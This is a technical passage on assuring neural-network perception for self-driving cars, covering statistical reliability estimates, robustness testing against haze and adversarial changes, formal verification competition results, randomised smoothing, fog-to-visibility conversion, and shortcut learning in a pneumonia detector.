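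They also tried the method on a ground robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign, including stop signs. Training on adversarial images had lowered the estimated failure probability in their earlier image experiments, but on the robot it reduced the detector's mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the results suggested that it could make the detector less reliable overall. A score that combines accuracy and robustness helps people notice this kind of trade-off. The model covers only classification, though, so it does not estimate how often a stop-sign detector misses a sign or puts it in the wrong place.

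### Updating the estimate for each situation

CUBICS uses far fewer divisions, which people can name. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations such as "rainy, at night" and keep a separate count of successes and failures for each. In its default form, the method starts every situation with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and then calculates

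estimated success rate = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (trials + 2)

These formulas come from subjective logic, a way of calculating with degrees of belief that researchers also apply to whole safety arguments. An uncertainty of 1 means there is no evidence. If the car cannot identify the situation with certainty, the method splits the evidence among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if the car estimates an 80% probability of rain and a 20% probability of dry weather, a missed sign adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

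Herd and colleagues first simulated eight situations with known failure rates, and after 5,000 trials the estimates had moved close to the true values. They then applied the method to YOLOv12, an object detector, using 10,000 images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. These are some of their results for finding people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
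|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure does not show the problem in fog. Under the method's own assumptions, a 95% interval for recall in fog at dawn or dusk runs from roughly 10% to 44%, well below the result for clear days. Herd and colleagues therefore seem too generous in citing this as a case where recall looks adequate but needs more testing. The better reason for caution is that the 22 people may come from only a few images, in which case they are not 22 independent trials.

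Combining the situations gives the same overall recall as pooling, 65.3%, but with about 21 times the uncertainty. By the formula above, the 24,650 people are then equivalent to about 1,150 independent trials. The extra uncertainty comes from having little data for some situations and from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs.

Herd and colleagues also tested what happens when the software assigns evidence to the wrong situation. They concluded that this mainly blurs the differences between situations and does not create false confidence, but the formulas suggest that it can in rare situations. If the software mislabeled just 1% of the people seen on clear days as seen in fog at dawn or dusk, estimated recall for the foggy situation would rise from 25% to about 51%, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. A team that relies on such estimates should check the weather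 labels in its rarest situations by hand.

The method has other limits, most of which Herd and colleagues list. It counts missing a person across the street the same as missing one directly in front of the car, gives old evidence as much weight as new evidence, and covers only the situations that someone has defined. Dividing situations finely also leaves many of them with almost no data. Their data included one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed. The estimated recall for that situation was 33%, with an uncertainty of 0.67, and these figures mostly reflect the two imaginary trials.

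### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian calculation needs a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test. When a test finds few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors could justify every detail of one. Conservative Bayesian inference, used in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), requires only a lower limit for the failure rate, such as the rate of unavoidable tyre failures, and a confidence θ that the true rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The method considers every prior that fits these statements and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the test.

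For a clean test, the worst prior puts all of the assessor's confidence exactly at the goal ε and all of the doubt just above p, the rate that the team wants to rule out. After n trials without a failure,

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The table shows how many trials without a failure this requires for 95% confidence. In the stop-sign example, the goal is 1 miss in 100,000. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the goal is a death rate one hundredth of that for human drivers.

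| Method | Encounters to show 1 miss in 10,000 | Miles to show the human death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure bound | 29,956 | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | about 8,300 | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence | about 57,100 | 476 million |

Strong prior confidence reduces the testing needed by nearly three quarters, so the team needs good evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues suggest placing this confidence in a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Justifying 90% confidence in a neural network is harder. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) split a network's failure rate into parts due to its architecture, its training and ambiguity in the task itself. They hope to link each part to evidence from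 development, but say that quantifying the link is an open challenge.

No amount of failure-free testing supports a failure rate below ε, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the rate is that low. Failures also increase the amount of testing required. After one death, showing a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, and 3.88 billion miles with the conservative method at 90% prior confidence.

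An update to the software raises a similar problem. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version's 69 million.

An assessor's confidence can also depend on how much detail the log records about each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that fails once, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log records only "one failure", further operation without failures can restore the assessor's confidence. If it records "one false alarm", the same prior assumptions can leave the assessor with no confidence, however long the monitor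 then runs without failing. This is because the assumptions allow for a good monitor that almost never raises false alarms and fails only by missing dangers, so a single false alarm is overwhelming evidence that the monitor is not of this kind. The less detailed log therefore supports the more optimistic conclusion. An assessor can avoid this loss of confidence by justifying a minimum rate for each type of failure.

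### Conformal guarantees and generalisation bounds

Conformal prediction works with a trained network of any size. For the stop-sign detector, a team could collect n new signs, record the detector's confidence in each, and use the lowest score as the threshold for reporting a sign. The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the next sign could equally well have appeared anywhere in the sequence. If so, its chance of scoring below all the others is at most 1 in n + 1. With 9,999 signs, the chance of a miss is at most 1 in 10,000.

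This guarantee does not get looser for large networks, but it is an average over all the sets of signs the team might have collected. Any one set has about a 37% chance of producing a miss rate above 1 in 10,000. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 29,956 signs, the same number the zero-failure bound requires.

The method has other drawbacks. If one of the collected signs is almost invisible, the threshold may fall so low that the car stops for red litter bins. If the detector gives one of them no score at all, the car will miss it at any threshold. The guarantee also applies only to signs overall. If 5% of encounters happen in rain, coverage could be 100% in clear weather and 80% in rain, and still be 99% overall. The guarantee no longer holds in a new city, because the signs there are not exchangeable with the old ones.

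Generalisation bounds try to limit the failure rate using the training data, so they need no separate test. The difficulty is that training chose the weights to fit those same images, so the bound has to hold for every network that training could have produced. A simple version assumes independent images and no errors in training. If it takes B bits to write down the network's weights, showing a failure rate below p with 95% confidence takes

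n ≈ (B × ln 2 + 3) / p

A small network with a million weights of 32 bits each would need about 222 billion images to show an error rate of 1 in 10,000. With 100,000 images, the formula gives an upper bound of 22,200%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Researchers have found much tighter bounds, for instance by compressing the network, but even a network described in 10,000 bits would need 69 million images under this formula. EASA wants developers to quantify such bounds, but showing the same error rate takes far fewer images with verification data. The weights are already fixed when the team runs the verification test, so B is zero and the formula becomes the zero-failure bound.

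### Before release and in shadow mode

Testing before release can show a miss rate of about 1 in 10,000 for one version of the detector, if the team can collect about 30,000 independent encounters. Showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many encounters. Such a test can't establish a rate of 10^-9 per hour, and it gives no direct evidence about conditions absent from the data or about the next version of the software. If the car has to be much safer than the test can show, the safety argument needs other support, such as a second sensor that fails independently.

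Shadow mode can supply much more data. The network runs in a car that a person or another system is driving, and the car records the network's answers without acting on them. Encounters then occur at their real frequencies. The example fleet could collect the 3 million encounters needed for a claim of 1 miss in a million in 150 days. Even so, a million cars driving two hours a day would need about four years without a failure to support a claim of 10^-9 failures per hour, and the manufacturer would probably update the network several times in that period.

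Someone also has to decide whether each recorded answer was right. Salako and Muhammad explain that later recordings can settle this if the system's answer did not change what happened next. A sign that the detector missed at 60 metres may be obvious at 10, and a map or the driver's stop can reveal other missed signs. But if the detector, the map and the driver all miss a sign, the log contains no record of the failure. People should therefore review a random sample of whole drives, including those in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

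False alarms are harder to judge. If the detector reports a nonexistent sign in shadow mode, the car doesn't brake, so the recording can't show whether braking would have caused the vehicle behind to hit it. Engineers have to simulate the other driver's reaction, and the result depends on their model of that driver. The human at the wheel also affects what the camera sees, by slowing down earlier or choosing a different lane than the system would. Shadow mode therefore gives good evidence about missed signs and much weaker evidence about how safely the car would drive itself.

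## Showing robustness to changes in the input

Every test image shows one sign at one moment, and the car will never see exactly that image again. The robustness claim (G7) extends a test result to images that differ from the tested one in some limited way, such as a little more fog or a few altered pixels.

### A claim about a set of images

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives the usual definition for a classifier, a network that assigns a label to each image. Let f be the network, x an image with the correct label y, and S(x) a set of changed versions of x. The network is locally robust at x if f(x) = y and

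f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x)

For a detector, the team also has to say which outputs are acceptable. For a photograph of a stop sign, the team could require at least one box that overlaps the sign and has a confidence above the car's threshold. This covers only missed signs, so the team needs a separate claim about images without stop signs to cover phantom signs.

The definition is meaningful only once the team specifies S(x). If S(x) contains only x, every network that labels x correctly is robust at x, and if it contains all possible images, no useful network is robust at x. A reviewer can check and dispute the claim that "the detector finds the sign in these 2,000 images at every haze level up to 0.5", but not the claim that "the detector is robust", because it leaves S(x) unspecified.

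### Which changes to include

| Set of changes | Typical limit | Hazard it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes chosen by an adversary | No colour value moves by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels | Someone tampers with the camera's data |
| Natural changes | Haze, blur, glare or camera motion up to a stated level | The car misses a sign in fog, through a dirty lens or on a rough road |
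| Physical attacks | Any colours at all, but only on part of the sign | Someone puts stickers on a sign |

Most research concerns small pixel changes, which are the easiest to define mathematically. Researchers limit these changes in three main ways. An L∞ limit caps the change to each colour value, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value in the image change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. An L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an L1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes.

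Fog changes pixels by more than such limits allow. Haze that moves every pixel halfway to white shifts a black pixel by about 127 levels, 16 times the usual limit of 8. But a single number describes the haze, while the small pixel changes can go in thousands of directions. Neither set of changes contains the other, so evidence of robustness to one is not evidence of robustness to the other.

*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) measured the robustness of two small traffic-sign classifiers to small pixel changes and to natural changes such as haze. For one image, both classifiers could fail at the same pixel change (0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1), but one withstood haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. For another image, one classifier tolerated three times as large a pixel change as the other, but less haze. A team that chose between networks by pixel robustness alone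 could therefore pick the one that handles haze worse.

Stickers cover few pixels but can change them completely, and the pattern has to keep fooling the network as the car approaches and the angle and light change. A team that worries about vandals therefore has to show robustness to a patch on the sign combined with natural changes to the whole scene. A result for one photograph of one stickered sign covers very few of these combinations.

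### Testing with corruptions

The simplest method is to alter test images and run the network on them. Paterson and colleagues define haze as

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 every pixel is the colour of the haze. Similar formulas describe blur, which averages neighbouring pixels, and contrast, which makes bright parts brighter and dark parts darker.

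For each image, their tool looks for the lowest level of haze, ε, at which the network goes wrong. It starts at ε = 0.5, then tries 0.75 if the network is right or 0.25 if it is wrong, and keeps halving the interval until it is narrower than 0.002. The team can then plot accuracy against the amount of haze.

They trained six classifiers to recognize seven German speed-limit signs. The most accurate on clear images, at 98.8%, remained the best until the haze level reached about 0.7, when one that was slightly less accurate on clear images overtook it. Among the four simpler networks, the best on clear images quickly fell behind the others as haze increased. These changes in ranking are a good reason to run such tests even if a team never writes a formal robustness claim.

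The halving search assumes that a network which classifies an image correctly at one level of haze also does so at lower levels, which is not always true. In a second experiment, on small photographs of animals and vehicles, one network labelled a truck correctly in very light haze, wrongly from a level of 0.0723 to at least 0.15, correctly again at 0.18 and wrongly at 0.365. The search reported 0.365 because it had skipped the levels where the network first failed.

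### Why surviving a weak attack proves little

An attack searches S(x) for an image on which the network fails. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on that image. If it finds none, either no such image exists or the search missed it.

Random noise is the weakest way to search for input changes that make a network fail. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 colour values. Suppose each has an equal effect on the network's score. An adversary who moves every value in the harmful direction shifts the score about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as far as typical random changes of the same size, because the effects of the random changes mostly cancel out. A detector can therefore pass a million noise tests and still fail on a change no larger than the noise.

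Stronger attacks use the network's gradient, which shows whether slightly raising each colour value would raise or lower the score. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and returns to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, runs PGD with 100 steps of 2 levels each, within a limit of 8 levels.

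Gradient attacks can also fail on networks that aren't robust. If a neuron outputs only +1 or −1, a small change in its input usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose how to change the network's input. Some published defences blocked gradient attacks in this way without making the network any more robust. AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, including one that needs no gradients, revealed this flaw in many of them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the test that researchers widely consider most reliable.

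In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools that try to prove networks robust or find counterexamples. One set of 45 cases used three networks built from +1 and −1 neurons and trained on German traffic signs. PyRAT found a counterexample in 1 case, Vibecheck in 22 and α,β-CROWN in 36, so a team that used only PyRAT would have missed at least 35 failures.

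The same competition included cases whose designers had hidden counterexamples from PGD. The tool that relied on PGD found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. These artificial cases do not show how often PGD misses ordinary failures, but they do show that a report that "PGD found no failures" does not prove there are none. A reviewer should ask which attacks the team ran, how many steps and restarts each used, and whether any did not use gradients. *Auto-ART* adds that testing under only one kind of limit on input changes can miss failures that occur under another.

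### Proving robustness for a small network

Formal verification covers every image in S(x) at once, without trying them one by one. A network with two inputs is enough to show how it works:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- output = h1 + h2 − 0.4

ReLU keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose a positive output means "stop sign". At the input (1, 0.5), both neurons give 0.5 and the output is 0.6. We want to know whether the output stays positive when each input value can change by up to a given amount.

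The quickest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value of each neuron separately. For changes of up to 0.1, x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest value of x1 − x2 is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the lowest value of x1 + x2 − 1 is 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3. The output is therefore at least 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2, which proves robustness for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

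For changes of up to 0.2, the lowest value of each neuron is 0.1, so the lower limit for the output is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.2. The proof fails, even though no change of this size makes the network fail. The calculated limit is too low because the first neuron is lowest when x2 = 0.7 and the second when x2 = 0.3, so they cannot both be at their lowest for the same input.

Linear bounds avoid this by carrying formulas forward instead of numbers. Both neurons are always positive in this range, so h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = x1 + x2 − 1. Adding them cancels x2:

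output = 2 × x1 − 1.4

The lowest value of x1 is 0.8, so the true minimum is 0.2 and the network is robust.

When a proof fails, a general remedy is branch and bound, which divides the problem into parts and bounds each part separately. With the crude intervals, dividing the range of x2 into halves raises the lower limit from −0.2 to 0, which is not quite enough. Dividing it into quarters raises the limit to 0.1 in every part, which completes the proof.

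Dividing the inputs is impractical for images, because splitting each of 3,072 values in two gives 2^3072 parts. Tools therefore often divide the problem by whether each neuron is on (positive) or off (zero). For changes of up to 0.28, each of the two neurons in the example can be on or off, which gives four combinations. The two cannot both be off, and in each of the other three combinations the network is linear and its output is at least 0.04. A network with 300 undecided neurons, meaning ones that could be on or off, could have 2^300 combinations, so good bounds are important for eliminating most of them early.

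The example network is robust to any change below 0.3. If changes of up to 0.35 are allowed, a verifier would find the counterexample (0.65, 0.5), where the output is −0.1. A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

### From Reluplex to VNN-COMP 2026

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which extended a standard method for solving linear constraints to handle ReLU neurons. They tried it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds each, and the leading tool took about two seconds for many of them.

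That tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main part of the competition, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 92%, and PyRAT came third with 79%.

The 94% needs some unpacking. "Solved" includes 1,182 counterexamples, so α,β-CROWN proved only 1,982 properties. About a third of the cases come from a sentence classifier with some 4,000 weights. Without them, the share solved falls to 91%. These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the more relevant sets:

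| Network | Weights | Cases | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with +1/−1 neurons | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photograph classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
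| Large photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor objects under camera motion | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Simplified object detector (YOLO) | not stated clearly | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |

How hard it is to show robustness depends on the type of neuron, the training and the size of S(x), as well as the size of the network. α,β-CROWN handled the competition's largest network easily, partly because some of those cases change only a few pixels, but it failed on more than a third of the cases for transformers with 70,000 weights.

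The last row is closest to the stop-sign detector. The property requires at least one box to keep identifying the object, which is what a team worried about missed signs would want. But the designers replaced most of the real detector with a much smaller network, and the images are only 52 pixels square. If engineers shrank a camera image from 1,040 pixels wide to that size, a distant stop sign 10 pixels wide would shrink to half a pixel. The result shows that tools can check this kind of property on a small network, but doesn't establish that they can do so on a production detector.

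### When verifiers disagree

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. The organisers counted an answer as incorrect if, for example, another tool produced a valid counterexample to a supposed proof, or if a tool's own counterexample failed when they ran the network on it. In the main part of the competition, Agate gave 955 incorrect answers, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Of these two kinds of error, only a false proof would be dangerous, but the published totals do not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples.

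The transformer results show how such an error could go unnoticed. ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the next best tool reported 123. The designers had already removed cases in which a strong PGD attack succeeded, so few known counterexamples could expose a false proof. ACT may simply be better at transformers, but at least 77 of its proofs lack confirmation from α,β-CROWN, and a safety argument should not rely on ACT alone for those.

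Rounding is also a problem, because most verifiers reason about exact numbers, while the car's processor rounds the result of every calculation. The competition's organisers therefore put counterexamples that work only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category. For a safety argument, a team can require a margin larger than the rounding error, use two tools with different methods, or use a tool that writes out a proof that a much simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues hope to require such proofs in future competitions.

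### How robust the best networks are

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which an attack finds no harmful change. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that no such change exists. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, *Auto-ART* lists a robust accuracy of 70.69% for the strongest of its ten networks at the L∞ limit of 8/255. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained specifically to be easy to verify, the best of which has a certified accuracy of 35.49% at the same limit. The two figures come from different networks, but they suggest how much lower certified accuracy is than robust accuracy.

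Smaller changes are easier to withstand, and the best certified accuracy in that group at 2/255 is 66.04%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 for one of the strongest networks. These figures are not miss rates for stop signs, which are much easier to recognise than 1,000 kinds of object. But they are very far from one failure in 500, and a team that required the same failure rate under worst-case pixel changes as in ordinary driving would probably never achieve it.

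### Randomised smoothing

Another way to obtain a guarantee is to change the classifier. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network f on each and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the label y for which P(f(x + δ) = y) is highest

Here δ is noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has a probability of at least p, and p is above 0.5, then g gives the same label for every change with an L2 size below

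R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The guarantee does not depend on the size or design of f. Intuitively, a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote cannot change much.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.25 and f classifies all of 10,000 noisy copies of an image as a stop sign. With 99.9% confidence, the probability p of that classification is at least 0.9993, so the certified radius R is about 0.8. Using 100,000 copies would increase R by only about 19%, even if f classified them all as a stop sign.

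A radius of 0.8 covers few of the image changes that occur on a road. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, it allows every colour value to change by about 4 levels out of 255. If the pixels differ from the colour of the haze by 0.5 on average, it covers haze levels up to about 0.03. In a camera image of a million pixels, it allows every colour value to change by about one eighth of a colour level.

*LipNeXt* (2026) also criticises smoothing because its guarantee is only probabilistic, with a typical error rate below 0.1%, and because certification takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image. At 10 frames per second, 10,000 runs per frame would mean 100,000 runs every second, although a team could certify in advance and use fewer runs per frame on the road. *LipNeXt* instead builds networks whose output cannot change with the input faster than a known rate, and scales this approach to billions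 of weights. The resulting guarantee is certain and needs no sampling.

Others try to make smoothing faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 limit of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The calculation uses a linear approximation of the network around each image, so a reviewer should ask whether the guarantee covers the network itself or only the approximation. An L1 limit of 3.0 is also just enough to turn one black pixel white, which is less than a sticker would normally change.

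### A haze level of 0.5 in metres

Hawkins used DeepCert to find that the stop-sign network keeps its required score of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. Converting that level into metres of visibility requires a model of fog.

The standard one has the same form as DeepCert's haze formula, but the amount of haze depends on distance. In Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, as in most such work, the share of light that reaches the camera from an object at distance d is e^(−βd), where β measures the thickness of the fog. The haze level is the rest:

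ε = 1 − e^(−βd)

*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) defines visibility V as the distance at which that share falls to 5%, which gives V = 2.996/β. At ε = 0.5, βd is 0.693, so

V = 2.996 × d / 0.693 ≈ 4.3 × d

The visibility that a haze level of 0.5 represents therefore depends on how far away the sign is. It is about 346 metres for a sign 80 metres away and about 86 metres for a sign 20 metres away. The table gives the haze level on a sign at three distances, and the distance at which the haze level reaches 0.5.

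| Visibility | Haze at 80 m | Haze at 40 m | Haze at 20 m | Haze reaches 0.5 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 116 m |
| 300 m | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 69 m |
| 165 m | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 38 m |
| 100 m | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 23 m |
| 50 m | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 12 m |

Verbal labels don't reliably indicate how thick fog is. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) calls a visibility of 300 to 500 metres "heavy" fog, while *FogDrive* (2026), a driving dataset, calls 165 metres "light" and 50 metres "dense". Hawkins's fog scale gives no distances.

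SR1 covers signs up to 80 metres away, but the DeepCert result supports detection at that distance only when visibility is at least 346 metres. When visibility is 50 metres, it supports detection only within about 12 metres of the sign. A car at 50 km/h that reacts in 0.3 seconds would then have to brake at 13 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. To stop at a gentle 3 m/s², it would have to approach at no more than about 27 km/h. This evidence does not establish that the network can detect signs from farther away, though it may well do so, because a score below 0.9 is not total failure.

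Hawkins also wants the network to be at least as good as a competent human driver in fog. People can just make out a dark object at roughly 5% contrast, the threshold used to define visibility, and at a haze level of 0.5 half of the contrast remains. Reading a sign takes more contrast than noticing a dark shape, but most drivers could probably still recognise a stop sign at that haze level. Evidence that stops at 0.5 therefore can't show that the network is as good as a human driver in fog, and the example includes no measurements of human drivers.

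It is also unclear what the curve measures. Hawkins calls the selected network "Model 3b", the name Paterson and colleagues give to one of their speed-limit classifiers. They scored that classifier by accuracy, and it never had to recognise a stop sign or find one in a street scene. If the two networks are the same, the curve is weak evidence about the stop-sign detector. Hawkins adds that DeepCert provides both test and formal evidence, but Paterson and colleagues proved results only for their smallest networks, on 30 images each, and only tested the larger ones, including Model 3b.

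Real fog may also affect a detector differently from fog simulated with the formula. People preferred Mohamed and Huang's synthetic fog to an established method's in 93% of comparisons. Yet detectors trained on it and then adapted to real fog with the usual settings did worse than detectors trained on real fog alone. With a higher learning rate they did slightly better, by up to 0.0117 in mean average precision. So training on fog that looks convincing to people can still make a detector worse in real fog. As with synthetic rain, a team should compare the results with those on real photographs, in this case taken in fog of measured visibility.

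### From robustness to safety

In their safety framework for neural networks, Zhao and colleagues accept local robustness as evidence for low-level claims, but not as sufficient evidence for a claim about the whole system. One reason is that it covers only the neighbourhoods of tested images. The proofs about camera motion in VNN-COMP cover shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between frames at 10 frames per second, so covering the gap between two frames would take about 70,000 such proofs, each with its own image. Local robustness makes strange behaviour between tested points less plausible, but at this scale it cannot replace the missing tests.

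This objection is weaker when a few numbers describe all the inputs. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds, so a proof leaves no untested points inside them, and engineers can let a runtime safeguard take over wherever a proof fails. Images can also be described by a few numbers if a generator draws them. In one set of VNN-COMP cases, one network draws a scene from five numbers, the distance to a vehicle and four that control the surroundings, and a second network checks the distance. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. Each proof covers a continuous range of scenes, but only scenes that the generator can draw.

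A network can also be stable but wrong, such as one that never reports a stop sign on any image. The definition rules this out at tested images by requiring the correct label, but not elsewhere. Even a good result on tested images can be misleading. In Paterson and colleagues' experiment, one class of sign, apparently the 50 km/h limit, seemed almost immune to haze because both of the larger classifiers gave that label to a completely blank image. On a foggy road, such a classifier would report a speed limit when no sign was visible. Testing images with no sign in them would expose the problem, as would setting an upper limit on haze beyond which the network must report that visibility is too poor.

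The remaining objection is that robustness can reduce accuracy. *VanillaBench* found that robust CIFAR-10 networks at the 8/255 limit were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same design. The networks with the best certified accuracy at that limit classify only about 57% of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy falls less when the set of changes is smaller. One network in *VanillaBench* reaches 95.51% on unaltered images and 87.28% under attack at an L2 limit of 0.5. It is therefore more sensible to train for the changes that the hazard analysis identified than for the largest set that researchers use.

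Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the operational profile. Suppose an ordinary detector misses 0.1% of signs in clear weather and 5% in fog, while a more robust one misses 0.3% and 1%. If 5% of encounters are in fog, the overall miss rates are 0.345% and 0.335%, so the robust detector is slightly better. If only 2% are in fog, the rates are 0.198% and 0.314%, and only the ordinary detector meets the target of 1 in 500 (0.2%).

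## Examining what the network represents internally

A detector that relies on a cue such as the junction behind the sign can pass its tests, and even tolerate fog and noise, yet fail in operation when the cue is missing. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the data but is not part of the task. The claim about internal representation (G6) exists mainly because of shortcuts.

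### A pneumonia detector that could recognise the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured the network's performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

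| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, which supplied no training images | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together, ranked by hospital alone | 0.861 |

Achieving the 0.861 in the last row takes no medical knowledge. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image is enough. A network could rank the images this way, because a second network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospital systems.

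The cue's availability doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used it, so Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When they made it roughly ten times as common at one as at the other, the score on new patients from those hospitals rose, but the gain did not extend to Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but even the top of its confidence interval (0.885) is below 0.931.

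No patient appeared in both the training and the test images, but the test still did not reveal the problem because both sets contained the same shortcut. Images from a third hospital exposed it, just as images from a new city might expose a detector that relies on junctions. A team that suspects a shortcut can therefore test for it without looking inside the network. Looking inside is most useful for shortcuts that nobody suspects, and these may be common. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that one ordinary image classifier needed the background to get the right answer on 35% of images.

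### Concept embedding analysis

Concept embedding analysis checks whether a network's activations encode a concept that people can name. For the stop-sign detector it has five steps:

1. Choose concepts that the task needs, such as the red face, the octagon and the lettering. Schwalbe and Schels suggest starting with those that a generator of synthetic scenes would need, or that similar networks are known to use.
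2. Label them, by marking where each concept appears in a set of images.
3. Train a linear predictor. Run the images through the finished network without changing its weights, and record the activations a at each position in one layer. Then fit weights w and a threshold so that w · a exceeds the threshold where the concept is present and stays below it elsewhere. The direction w is the concept embedding.
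4. Score the predictor on new images by set intersection over union (set IoU). It works like the IoU for boxes, but adds up the shared areas and the covered areas over all the images before dividing one by the other.

5. Measure the concept's influence on the output with the directional derivative, which is how fast the output changes when the activations move in the direction w:

   influence = (gradient of the output with respect to a) · w

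Steps 4 and 5 can give opposite answers. Suppose a layer has just two activations, one for octagons and one for junctions, and the later layers compute

stop-sign score = 0.1 × octagon + 3 × junction

A predictor for octagons would work perfectly with w = (1, 0), so the concept would score well in step 4. But octagons have an influence of only 0.1, compared with 3 for junctions, so the network hardly uses its representation of octagons.

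### The digit "3"

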